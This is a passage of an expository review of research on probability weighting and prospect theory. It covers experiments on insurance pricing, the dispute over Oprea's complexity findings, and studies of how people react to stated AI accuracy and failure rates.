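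Zimmer, Gründl and colleagues (2014) used a large real stake in *An incentive-compatible experiment on probabilistic insurance*. Each of 181 participants in Germany received a picture of a coin collection worth €800 and was told that the collection had a 5% chance of being stolen. At the end of the study, one participant chosen at random would own the real collection and receive its value in cash, unless a draw from a bingo cage showed that it had been stolen.

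The participants stated the most they would pay for each of four insurance contracts, with a 0%, 1%, 2% or 3% chance that the insurer would not pay. A sealed envelope held the selling price. Anyone who had offered at least that much would buy at that price, so nobody could gain by understating what the insurance was worth to them. The researchers stated the risk in numbers because an earlier group had badly misjudged verbal descriptions. That group's average guess was 8% for an insurer rating that corresponds to a 0.3% annual chance of default. Stating the number makes it less likely that overestimation is mistaken for overweighting.

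The table shows prices for the 168 participants who wanted any insurance. The last two columns show the results of the discount formula above for a 5% chance of theft.

| Chance of no payment | Median price | Mean price | Fall in median | Fall in mean | Fall predicted by 1992 curve | Fall predicted by Prelec's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €54 | €92 | | | | |
| 1% | €49 | €69 | 9% | 25% | 5% | 18% |
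| 2% | €40 | €57 | 26% | 38% | 8% | 23% |
| 3% | €29 | €46 | 46% | 50% | 10% | 26% |

When real money was at stake, people still demanded far more than a 1% discount for a 1% risk. The evidence that the first percentage point of risk matters most is mixed. The mean price falls by €23 for the first point, then by €12 and €11. The drop is also largest at the first point in a regression that compares each person's price with the contract's expected payout. But the median price falls by €5, €9 and €11, so the first point has the smallest effect. The means are strongly affected by people who would pay a great deal for certainty. At the 90th percentile, the price drops from €222 to €150 for the first point and by only €25 for each of the next two.

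Both weighting curves also underestimate the response to a 3% risk, at which the median price had fallen by almost half. They predict that people will react sharply to the first percentage point and much less to each further one. The layout of the experiment may partly explain the large drop, because the participants saw all four contracts on one screen, in the same order. Someone who has just priced the 1% contract may feel that the 2% contract should be noticeably cheaper. Customers who read a ranking of models can compare risks in the same way, unlike those who see the failure rate of only one AI service.

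People's responses varied a lot. About 77% of those who wanted insurance would pay something for each of the four contracts. Only six people (4%) refused every contract that might not pay out. An AI service with a small stated failure rate may therefore lose few customers, but many of the rest may want a discount.

Zimmer and colleagues used these answers as a demand curve and calculated that an insurer would maximize its value by eliminating its chance of default, even if doing so was costly. An AI developer can't copy that strategy, because testing can't establish a failure rate of zero.

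### Replications and differences between people

The certainty effect is one of the more dependable findings behind prospect theory. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the 1979 problems in 19 countries and found both the certainty effect and the overweighting of small probabilities in every one. In two of their three tests of the certainty effect, results did not vary significantly between countries. The results that failed to replicate all involved the reflection effect, the tendency for attitudes to risk to reverse when gains become losses. This is some reason for caution in applying the findings to AI failures, which many people will think of as losses.

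About 77% of the effects that Ruggeri and colleagues measured in individual countries were also smaller than in the original 1979 study. They tested choices between pairs of options and did not estimate a weighting curve, so their results support the direction of the predictions but provide little evidence about whether a 1% risk should have a weight of 0.040 or 0.067.

A pattern that holds across a population can fail to predict how one person responds. Ruggeri and colleagues compared answers to 13 pairs of problems. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the responses, but about half of those were equally consistent with expected utility. Most commonly, a person gave five responses out of 13 that only prospect theory could explain. In a similar study by Millroth and colleagues, which Ruggeri and colleagues cite, the most common number was two. Nearly three quarters of the people in that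 study had low numeracy, which may have contributed to the difference.

In *Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey*, Rieger, Wang and Hens (2017) estimated the parameters from a standardized survey in 53 countries. They found differences between countries that were partly related to economic conditions and culture, and differences in probability weighting between men and women. Ruggeri and colleagues, by contrast, found reliable gender differences in fewer than half of their problems, and no demographic variable that consistently predicted people's choices. The two results are compatible, since a modest difference in the weighting curve need not change which of two options a person picks.

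The research also covers some populations much better than others. About 60% of the estimates that Imai and colleagues collected come from Europe, and 80% come from university students. From these estimates, they put the probability at 99.2% that a new study would find the usual insensitivity to probability. This is strong evidence about the shape of the curve in the kinds of gambles researchers use, but weaker evidence about a shop owner in Lagos who reads a system card. A curve for AI failures would have to be fitted to people's choices about AI.

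### Failure rates too small for the experiments

Some published failure rates, such as OpenAI's forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns, are far below anything in these experiments. A person can put such a number into any of the formulas, but the answer depends heavily on which one:

| Probability | 1992 loss curve (g = 0.69) | Gonzalez-Wu (c = 0.68, d = 0.98) | Prelec (a = 0.65, b = 1) |
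|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.130 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| 8.6 in 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00007 | 0.00008 | 0.004 |

The highest weight is only 17% above the lowest at 5%, but more than 50 times the lowest at one in a million. Most of this gap comes from the shape of the formulas. The 1992 and Gonzalez-Wu curves both behave like a power of p near zero, so each tenfold cut in the probability reduces the weight by roughly the same factor. On Prelec's curve, each tenfold cut has a smaller effect than the one before. Replacing 0.69 with 0.61, the 1992 parameter for gains, raises the 1992 curve's weight at one in a million only to about 0.0002.

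We can't tell from the data which formula is right for probabilities this small. Imai and colleagues note that the Prelec and Gonzalez-Wu curves can be told apart only at extreme probabilities, which experiments rarely include for practical reasons. If a laboratory offered a one-in-a-million chance of a loss, it would almost never have to impose the loss, so participants would have little reason to take the risk seriously.

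A single weighting curve may not describe how everyone treats very small probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, described the weighting function as unstable near its endpoints. They repeated the warning in 1992, writing that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. If half of a service's customers ignore a one-in-a-million risk and the other half are very worried about it, the average decision weight would be moderate and describe neither group.

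al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009), in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, show that the standard formulas fail in a systematic way here. As the probability approaches zero, the weight becomes an ever larger multiple of it. The formulas therefore predict that people will fully insure against any sufficiently rare loss, even when the insurance is overpriced and has fixed costs. In practice, people often ignore extremely unlikely events.

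A failure with a one-in-a-million chance of costing a company $1 million has an expected loss of $1. If the value function is linear, so that every dollar counts the same, a manager who follows the 1992 curve would pay about $72 to remove the risk, and one who follows Prelec's curve would pay about $4,000. A manager who dismisses the risk would pay nothing, but all three formulas predict some payment for any probability above zero.

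## Why some people exaggerate small risks and others ignore them

The weighting curve describes how much a small chance of failure influences people's choices, but it doesn't explain why. Ben, the shop owner, knows that the agent fails in 1 of 100 tasks and still pays $3 to avoid an expected loss of $2. He may dislike the risk, find it hard to work out what a 1% chance of losing $200 is worth to him, or have only a vague sense of how small 1% is. The reason matters to a developer who publishes a failure rate, because clearer wording might change Ben's choice if he is making an error but not if he is acting on a preference.

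### Probability weighting without any risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether probability weighting also appears in choices without risk. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes. In one example, 10 boxes contained $25 each and 90 contained nothing. Under the lottery rule, participants received the contents of one box picked at random, which gave them a 10% chance of $25. Under the other rule, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they received the total of all the boxes divided by 100, which is always $2.50. Participants valued the boxes under each rule by choosing between them and a list of sure amounts that rose in $1 steps.

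A person may reasonably value the lottery above or below $2.50, depending on how they feel about risk, but valuing the mirror at anything other than $2.50 is a mistake that can only lose them money.

Participants made this mistake in the pattern that prospect theory predicts for risky choices. They overvalued the mirror when few boxes contained money and undervalued it when most did, and these errors reversed when the boxes contained losses. Among the 184 people in the main experiment, this fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. People who showed prospect theory's patterns strongly with mirrors also tended to show them strongly with lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Just 14% of participants showed the patterns only with lotteries, as everyone should if the patterns were purely a taste for or against risk.

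Oprea concludes that much of what looks like probability weighting comes from shortcuts that people use when something is hard to value. Describing the gambles with four boxes instead of 100 barely changed the results, so the difficulty doesn't seem to be arithmetic. The pattern was stronger among people who decided quickly or gave inconsistent answers, and weaker among students who played for five times the money.

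If Oprea is right, Ben's extra dollar is probably a mistake, and a developer could help him by making the decision easier. But stating the expected loss may not be enough. Oprea notes there is little evidence that showing people a gamble's expected value changes how they value the gamble, and Tversky and Kahneman's students had the expected value on the screen. Oprea also tested no probability below 10%, which is ten times the failure rate Ben faces.

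### The dispute over confused participants

In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analyzed Oprea's data and came to a different conclusion, which Simonsohn summarized on the blog Data Colada. About 75% of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions about the rules. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts. So those who best understood the task mostly showed probability weighting only when there was a risk.

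Confused people can appear to weight probabilities because of how the lists work. The correct value of 10% of $25 is $2.50, and most amounts on the list are higher, so someone who answers at random will usually overvalue it. For 90% of $25, most amounts are too low, so random answers will usually undervalue it. In Oprea's study, 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

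Suppose 100 shop owners say how much they would pay to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200. Ninety of them answer $2, and ten pick a number at random between $0 and $200, which averages $100. The mean answer is $11.80, almost six times the expected loss, even though the 90 owners who answered $2 didn't exaggerate the risk. The median is still $2. Tversky and Kahneman reported medians, which partly protects their $3 figure from this problem.

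In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objects to Banki et al.'s reliance on the median. When he kept only the participants who made no errors but used means, the pattern still appeared in mirrors. About three quarters of these participants' deviations from expected value went in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors was about as strong as before.

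Oprea also argues that the questions were there to teach the rules, since participants had to correct each error before continuing. The error rate for mirrors fell by more than half over the course of the questions, and only 10% of participants repeatedly answered as if a mirror were a lottery. He thinks the total number of errors mostly measures how little effort people made, and that low effort produces the pattern.

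The mean and the median disagree because many careful participants valued mirrors correctly, while those who didn't mostly erred in the same direction. Simonsohn (2025) replied in *“Complexity” 2* that the mean describes almost nobody, since only about 3% of people gave a value close to the mean for the mirror worth $2.50. The median is the better guide to what a typical careful person does. Random answers on these lists also tend to err in the same direction, so the direction of the errors doesn't settle the dispute. Simonsohn argued on Data Colada that random answers could explain the correlation too, since someone who answers carelessly about mirrors will probably do the same with lotteries.

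Choices between two options avoid the problem with lists, because random answers push the results towards an even split. In Wu's experiment with such choices, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones in lotteries, but not in mirrors. However, only about half chose the 10% lottery, fewer than prospect theory would suggest. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which two-option choices were nearly identical for lotteries and mirrors, so this evidence is mixed too.

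In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that people can show the pattern without risk but argues that this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general principles of perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature, so they had no reason to expect its patterns only in gambles. They also never claimed that the patterns were rational. Wakker argues that complexity helps explain probability weighting rather than replacing it.

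Oprea partly agrees. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, he writes that the patterns are real and that the question is whether they reflect tastes or shortcuts. The dispute therefore matters little for predicting whether Ben will pay $3 for the check, but it affects whether a developer should try to talk him out of it.

### Which choices count as mistakes

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of telling mistakes from preferences in experiments with more than 4,000 people. The researchers checked whether people understood their options, asked how confident they were in each choice, and, like Oprea, looked for the same behaviour in tasks without risk.

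They applied these tests to two common patterns: the tendency to avoid even small gambles, and the common ratio effect, which is closely related to the certainty effect. In an example of the common ratio effect, a person may prefer $23 for sure to an 80% chance of $30, but prefer a 16% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $23. Both chances in the second pair are a fifth of those in the first, so expected utility theory implies that the person should make the same choice in both.

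The tests gave mixed evidence on whether both patterns were mistakes. People behaved similarly in the riskless tasks, which suggested that the patterns were mistakes. However, people were more confident when they chose the safe option, which suggested the opposite. Misunderstanding the options didn't explain the patterns. When one option was a sure amount, people chose it 75% of the time if they had described both options correctly and 67% of the time if they had not.

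Bernheim and colleagues then looked at why the tests disagreed. They asked people to explain their low confidence in risky choices, and in half the cases the most important reason was that their chosen option was risky. A person can be sure that a gamble is the right choice and still doubt that it will turn out well.

The similar behaviour in riskless tasks came mostly from people who thought those tasks involved risk. In a version modelled on Oprea's, a prominent reminder that there was no risk nearly eliminated both patterns in the riskless choices, while people kept avoiding risk in the real gambles. Errors on the comprehension questions also predicted later misunderstandings, even though participants had received corrections. This weakens Oprea's argument that his questions had cleared up the confusion.

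These results make it more likely that people who pay to avoid a risk mean to do so, and a developer shouldn't assume that customers will accept a risk once they understand it. But the study didn't estimate a weighting curve, and even its check of understanding missed about a quarter of the clear mistakes in the riskless tasks. Some of Ben's extra dollar could still be an error that nobody can reliably detect.

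### How a noisy reading of 1% moves towards the middle

People may also exaggerate small probabilities because they are unsure of their own judgment. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber call this doubt cognitive uncertainty. Someone who has to put a price on a 1% risk makes a rough estimate, doubts it, and moves it toward a default somewhere in the middle of the range. The greater the doubt, the closer the answer is to the default. As a result, people treat small risks as larger than they are and large risks as smaller, and they respond too little to the difference between a 1% risk and a 2% risk.

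Doubt can also make people cautious. *Caution in the Face of Complexity* (de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues, 2025) re-analyzed Enke and Graeber's data and found that, besides the pull towards the middle, going from no doubt to complete doubt lowered the value people put on a lottery by about 27%. In one of the paper's own experiments, people valued a two-stage lottery $2.60 less than a simple one, even though both gave a 50% chance of winning overall.

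A failure rate per attack also has two stages, because the reader must combine the chance of meeting an attack with the chance that it succeeds. People who find this difficult may value the service less, whatever the two numbers are. This is only a guess, because de Clippel and colleagues studied winnings rather than failures.

Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, trace the curve to an earlier step, the way the brain represents a probability. In their model, the shop owner's brain turns "1%" into a noisy signal, so the same number seems somewhat larger at some times than at others. The brain then corrects this signal by Bayes' rule, using the owner's expectations about which probabilities are common.

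In this model, a small probability can seem too large for three reasons:

- **The boundary at zero.** A probability can't be negative, so a noisy estimate of 1% has much more room to be too high than too low.
- **Uneven precision.** The brain distinguishes probabilities most finely near 0% and 100%. A signal for a small probability therefore fits a wider range of larger values than of smaller ones, and the best guess moves up.
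- **Expectations.** The estimate moves towards the probabilities that the person considers common.

A simplified version shows how the pull works. It uses log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which are about −4.6 for 1% and 0 for 50%. If the noise and the owner's expectations both follow a bell curve on this scale, the best guess is a weighted average:

log odds of the guess = k × log odds of the signal + (1 − k) × log odds of the expected rate

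The weight k is the variance of the owner's expectations divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. It is 1 when there is no noise and falls as the noise grows. The table shows the guess when the signal is 1%.

| Rate the owner expected | Guess with more noise (k = 0.69) | Guess with less noise (k = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

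With an expected rate of 50% and k = 0.69, the 1% risk gets a weight of 0.040. The Gonzalez-Wu formula gives the same weight for c = 0.69 and d = 1, because the two equations are identical in this case. An apparently fixed insensitivity to probability could therefore be noise.

The same process can make someone play down a risk, as the bottom row shows. An owner who expects software to fail in 0.1% of uses treats a stated 1% as about 0.5%. If clearer wording reduced the noise, the owner who expected 50% would worry less and the owner who expected 0.1% would worry more. A developer who measured only the average response might see little change, even though both owners had become more accurate.

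Tong and colleagues tested their fuller model on data from 86 people who had judged what percentage of the dots in a display were one colour, and on data from lottery pricing and risky choices. The model predicted responses better than fixed weighting curves did. In a new experiment, they showed people dot percentages that clustered around two values, and people's expectations adapted to those clusters. This suggests that readers who often see very small failure rates might come to expect them.

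The evidence from dots is less relevant to published failure rates, because people have to estimate the proportion of dots but can read "1%" exactly. Ben can repeat the number without error, so if noise affects him, it must affect his sense of how much 1% matters. Asking him what failure rate he believes would distinguish him from Ana, but it wouldn't reveal this kind of mistake.

### Ignoring a risk or worrying about it

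A noisy reading of the probability can make an owner pay too little to avoid a rare failure, but it can't easily explain why some people would pay nothing. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), McClelland, Schulze and Coursey had people bid for insurance in laboratory auctions. When the chance of a loss was 1%, the bids formed two clusters, one at zero and the other far above the expected loss.

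One explanation is that people first decide whether a risk deserves attention. Those who dismiss it treat its probability as zero. The others think about the loss itself, and the small probability does little to reduce their concern.

An average curve can badly mispredict individual choices when some people exaggerate a small risk and others ignore it. Suppose ten companies each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure that costs $10,000, so the expected loss is $1. Six would pay nothing to remove the risk, and four would pay up to $10 each. The average is $4, so a curve fitted to it would weight the failure at four times its actual probability. A developer who relied on this curve would expect all ten companies to buy protection at $3 and none at $5, but four would buy it at either price.

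The developer also might not reduce the demand for protection by making the product safer. If the four worried companies can't tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, they will still pay $10 after a tenfold improvement, when the expected loss is only 10 cents. The other six already pay nothing, so the improvement changes nobody's behaviour.

People can be insensitive to even a hundredfold difference between small probabilities. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman asked people to judge the risk from a chemical plant. People told that the chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000 judged the risk much like people told that it was 1 in 10 million. They could distinguish the probabilities only when they were also given fairly detailed comparisons with other risks, such as dying in a car accident.

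A customer who reads that an AI service violates a policy in 8.6 of 100,000 conversation turns may likewise understand the number but not know whether to find it alarming. In that case, the stated rate has little influence on the customer's choice, which depends mostly on the kind of failure described.

Rottenstreich and Hsee tested how the kind of outcome matters in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a painful but harmless electric shock or a loss of $20, at different probabilities. The median answers were:

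| Chance | To avoid the shock | To avoid losing $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7 | $1 |
| 99% | $10 | $18 |

As the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the amount people would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half, while the amount they would pay to avoid the monetary loss rose 18-fold. Rottenstreich and Hsee suggest that people respond to emotionally charged outcomes based on how imagining them feels. A shock is unpleasant to imagine whether its chance is 1% or 99%, so the probability matters less.

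If this also applies to AI failures, customers will respond differently to the same failure rate depending on the harm. A wrong order mostly costs money, so a shop owner may respond fairly closely to how often it happens. An agent sending a customer's medical records to a stranger is much more upsetting to imagine. Cutting this failure rate from 1% to 0.1% would prevent 90% of the failures but might reduce people's worry by much less. Weighting curves fitted to gambles over money probably underestimate this insensitivity to probability.

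### Aversion to failure itself

Some people may dislike the chance of failing regardless of how much a failure costs. Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, tested this with pairs of gambles, each with four equally likely outcomes. In one pair, participants chose between these:

| | Outcomes | Chance of a loss | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | −45, +0.50, +1, +52 | 25% | +2.13 |
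| Gamble B | −40, −1, −0.50, +56 | 75% | +3.63 |

Gamble B has a higher average, a smaller worst loss and a larger best gain. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters also assigns it a higher value. Its only disadvantage is that it replaces two tiny gains with two tiny losses. Yet in choices of this kind, Zeisberger's participants tended to prefer the gamble with the lower chance of losing. They behaved similarly when dividing money between gambles, deciding how much to invest, and learning the probabilities from outcomes.

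Zeisberger suggests that the value of an outcome jumps at the reference point, so even the smallest loss carries a fixed penalty. Suppose each wrong order costs Ben $200 to undo and bothers him as much as losing another $100. A 1% failure rate is then as bad for him as losing 0.01 × $300 = $3 an order, which is what he pays for the check, even though he gives the 1% its proper weight.

A full refund would remove the $200 but not the extra $100, so Ben would still pay up to $1 an order to avoid failures. If the failure rate instead fell tenfold, to 0.1%, the most he would pay for the check would fall tenfold too, to 30 cents, whereas on the 1992 curve the weight of a failure would fall only about fivefold. A developer could therefore learn more about customers like Ben by asking them about two failure rates instead of one.

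It is unclear how far this aversion extends to rare failures. Zeisberger avoided small probabilities to keep probability weighting from complicating the results, and every outcome in the basic design had at least a 25% chance. Zeisberger also cites a study by Diecidue and colleagues that found no aversion to the probability of losing when people stated what gambles, even complicated ones, were worth to them. The aversion may be stronger when people compare two options side by side and can easily see a difference in the number of losses.

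## Experiments in which people are told how often an AI is wrong

When an experiment uses an AI's accuracy as the odds of a gamble, people respond to it much as they do to other odds. The probability weighting curve therefore seems to apply to stated failure rates, at least in choices about money. The stated rate often has less influence when people do a task with an AI's help, and many of their reasons for rejecting the AI are unrelated to probability weighting.

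### Gambles reworded as AI accuracy

Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026) directly tested whether prospect theory applies to AI accuracy. In their first experiment, 91 participants were given the theory's classic choices, reworded so that an AI's accuracy replaced the probability. For example, an 80% chance of a gain might become an investment chosen by an AI that is correct 80% of the time. The participants' choices broadly matched earlier results for ordinary gambles.

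Participants also responded differently depending on whether they read how often the AI was correct or how often it was incorrect, but this difference disappeared at extreme rates. Many of the rates developers publish are extreme, so the choice between "99% correct" and "1% incorrect" may not matter much. The evidence for this is weak, though, because most people may pick the same option under either wording at extreme rates, and a sample of 91 could easily miss a small difference.

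In the second experiment, 20 participants gave certainty equivalents, the sure amounts they found as good as relying on the AI, at 11 levels of accuracy. Kamada and colleagues fitted the Gonzalez-Wu formula to the answers and got a sensitivity of 0.694 and a height of 0.936. These are close to the averages of 0.68 and 0.98 that Imai and colleagues calculated from experiments with ordinary gambles. The table shows the fitted weights.

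| Stated accuracy | Decision weight | Weight lost compared with certainty | Lost weight ÷ failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.042 | 4.2 |
| 95% | 0.88 | 0.122 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.189 | 1.9 |

On this curve, going from 99% to 100% accuracy adds about three times as much weight as each percentage point between 90% and 95%.

The close match with ordinary gambles is encouraging, but 20 people are too few to establish a curve for AI users in general. The participants were students, and the tasks were about investments. The experiment tested no accuracy levels between 99% and 100%, where many published success rates fall. The formula gives 99.9% accuracy a weight of 0.991, but the experiment did not test that value.

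Careless answers are also a concern, as they were in the dispute over Oprea's experiments. In a group of 20 people, a few such answers could make a 1% failure rate look more important than it is to most of the group.

The experiments also leave out much of what makes an AI service different from a gamble. A participant who compares a sure amount with an investment by a 95% accurate AI can't do the AI's job instead, check its work or ask whether the 95% applies to the case at hand. The results suggest that people still treat odds in their usual way when the odds describe an AI, but they don't show that a shop owner who has these options will do the same.

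### Changing the number to offset the curve

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria, Gupta and Hazon tested their proposal to adjust the displayed probabilities to offset users' weighting. Under their version of the 1992 formula, people give a stated 90% a weight of about 0.79, so the screen should show roughly 90% for an event with a 79% chance.

The exact inverse of the weighting formula has no simple form, so they used an approximation:

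displayed probability ≈ p^(1/g) / (p^(1/g) + (1 − p)^(1/g))^(1/g)

With g = 0.71, it changes the numbers as follows:

| Model's probability | Displayed probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 80% | 94% |

The approximation fails near the top of the scale, where it turns 95% into 100.7%. The exact inverse would give about 99%. A developer who applied the exact inverse to a 95% success rate would display a failure rate of about 1% instead of the true 5%, which may be dishonest.

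Nizri and colleagues compared five displays:

- the model's original probabilities
- calibrated probabilities, adjusted to match how often the event happens
- calibrated probabilities with the inverse-weighting correction
- original probabilities with the correction
- a control with probabilities like those in the third display, but with outcomes drawn at random

In the first experiment, 150 people, 30 with each display, imagined planning an outdoor activity. For each of 20 days, they saw the chance of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. In the second, 175 people, 35 with each display, played loan officers. They read about each borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the model's probability of repayment and could then change their rating. After every case in both experiments, participants learned what had happened and rated their trust in the model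 from 1 to 7.

The researchers then correlated each person's ratings with the predictions. In both experiments, the correlation was highest for calibrated probabilities with the correction. It was significantly higher than for every other display except, in the loan experiment, the corrected original probabilities.

Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's actions followed the rain forecasts, although it cut the forecasts' average error from about 9 percentage points to less than 1. Reported trust also did not differ significantly between the displays, except for the control with random outcomes. A survey of trust alone would therefore have missed the effect of the correction.

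These results fit prospect theory's account of how people weight probabilities, here applied to AI. But the support is indirect, because the researchers never estimated the participants' weighting curve. They took g = 0.71 from Americans' answers about ordinary gambles in the international survey by Rieger and colleagues, and did not compare it with other values. A correction that exaggerated the numbers more, or in a different way, might have worked just as well.

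Most of the changes in the table push probabilities further apart. People's ratings on a five-point scale may follow widely spaced numbers more closely whatever the shape of their weighting curves, because the difference between 4.5% and 94% is harder to overlook than the difference between 10% and 80%. In an earlier study cited by Nizri and colleagues, Vodrahalli and colleagues chose their numbers without prospect theory and found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was.

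A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, either. A loan officer who gave a rating of 5 gained 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents otherwise, while a rating of 4 gained or lost 5 cents. The best strategy was therefore to answer 5 whenever repayment was more likely than not, and 1 whenever it was less likely. Someone who followed it would give the same rating to borrowers with a 55% and a 95% chance of repaying, so their ratings would not rise smoothly with the probability.

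Participants in the control condition saw probabilities like those in the corrected display, but their actions followed the predictions significantly less. This difference must have come from the outcomes they saw, so participants were learning from experience as well as from the stated probabilities.

A 2026 conference summary of *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* concludes that the correction helps both people who depend entirely on the model, as in the rain experiment, and people who use it as a second opinion, as in the loan experiment. That conclusion is reasonable for everyday predictions, but there is little basis for extending it to rare failures, because participants in the rain experiment imagined a place where it rains on about half of all days.

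### Accuracy rates and error rates

A developer can report the same performance as an accuracy rate or an error rate. Psychologists call the effect of this choice on people's judgments attribute framing. For example, people tend to rate meat more highly when it is labeled 75% lean than when it is labeled 25% fat.

Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), tested this with 468 people who imagined choosing an AI system for an organization. The most accurate system was also the hardest to understand:

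| System | Accuracy wording | Error wording | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% | Full |
| B | 85% | 15% | Partial |
| C | 95% | 5% | None |

Each person read only one of the two wordings, along with an explanation such as "in 100 cases, a correct prediction is made 85 times on average". The system was meant to assess patients, job applicants, borrowers or criminal offenders, depending on the group.

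The researchers expected people who read error rates to focus on avoiding losses and therefore choose the more accurate systems. Choices moved slightly in that direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. A moderate effect is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect of accuracy wording, compared with error wording, ranges from a 42% decrease to a 14% increase in the odds of choosing a more accurate system.

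The lack of a clear effect doesn't contradict prospect theory, because the theory's prediction again depends on the disputed loss-aversion coefficient. On the 1992 curves, raising accuracy from 85% to 95% adds 0.14 to the weight of a correct result. Describing the same change as a drop in errors from 15% to 5% removes 0.105 from the weight of an error, and that amount is multiplied by the coefficient. The two wordings should therefore have equal effects at a coefficient of about 1.3, which is well within the range of published estimates. The error wording should make accuracy matter more only if the coefficient is higher than that.

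People who read accuracy rates considered the system they had chosen more competent and trusted it more, although both differences were less than a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. The wording therefore affected trust but not choices, whereas the altered probabilities in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* affected behaviour but not trust.

The system's purpose affected participants' preferences more than the wording did. The odds of preferring a more accurate system were nearly twice as high for diagnosing an eye disease as for hiring or credit scoring. Participants may have thought a medical error would do more harm, or that they wouldn't understand a medical explanation anyway.

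Wording may have more influence when people decide whether to accept a particular recommendation. Hunsicker and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Kim and Song in which people solved a problem with an AI. They were more likely to change their answer to match the AI's after reading that it was 80% accurate than after reading that it had a 20% error rate. In a 2019 study by Septiari and Goedono, people also accepted more advice from a decision aid that was "correct in 8 out of 10 cases" than from one that was "incorrect in 2 out of 10".

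Kim and Song's participants accepted the AI's answers most often when they read no performance figure. Perhaps they had assumed that a computer would be right nearly every time, so 80% disappointed them under either wording. In prospect theory's terms, their expectation may have been the reference point. If so, the result shouldn't discourage a developer whose system succeeds in 99.8% of tasks from publishing that figure, because it could be higher than customers expect.

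Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) found that people rated an algorithm's recommendations more favourably when the numbers had more decimal places. A score of 97.13% might therefore impress readers more than 97%, although the extra digits don't help a shop owner judge the next order.

### Losses and the choice between a human and an AI

Two studies kept the failure rate the same and varied whether a failure took money away or only prevented a gain. They came to opposite conclusions about how this affects the choice between a human and an AI.

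Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, let people delegate a task to a human or an AI assistant. When good performance earned money, participants strongly preferred the human, even when they had evidence that the AI did better. When poor performance cost them money they already had, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. The pattern held across tasks of differing complexity and incentives of different sizes. Bockstedt and Buckman attribute it to people paying more attention to the situation when they can lose something.

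Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, expected a similar result but found the reverse. Their 200 students first earned money in a tedious coding task and then chose whether an algorithm or a human expert would make an investment for them. They knew the odds of both:

| | Money earned first | With the algorithm | With the expert | Chose the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
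| **Possible loss** | €5 | 30% chance of losing €3 | 40% chance of losing €3 | 23% |
| **Possible gain** | €2 | 70% chance of winning €3 | 60% chance of winning €3 | 9% |

In both groups, each student ended up with either €5 or €2 and was more likely to get €5 with the algorithm. Choosing the expert reduced the average payment from €4.10 to €3.80. More than twice as many students chose the expert when they could lose money.

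Neither probability weighting nor loss aversion can explain why some students chose the expert. Every version of the weighting curve gives more weight to a 40% chance of losing €3 than to a 30% chance. Loss aversion makes both losses feel worse without changing which is more likely. These students must have had another reason, such as a dislike of letting an algorithm make the decision. Bizer and colleagues suggest that this dislike grows when the consequences seem more serious.

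The two studies may conflict because their participants differed in how much they preferred the human to begin with. Bockstedt and Buckman's participants strongly preferred the human, and greater attention to the task could weaken that preference. Bizer and colleagues put the two failure rates side by side, so 91% of the students who could only gain already chose the algorithm, leaving almost no preference for the human to weaken. A third study, by Lin and colleagues, found that the difference between gains and losses affected people's trust in human advice but not in a computer's. The evidence doesn't justify advising developers to present an AI either as a way to avoid losses or as a way to make gains.

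These studies suggest a test for probability weighting. A decision weight depends on the probability of failure, not on who fails. If Ben pays $3 to have an AI agent's work checked only because he overweights a 1% risk, he should pay the same to check the work of a human assistant who gets 1% of orders wrong. If he would pay less to check the human's work, something besides probability weighting affects his choice.

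### Risk preferences and autonomous vehicles

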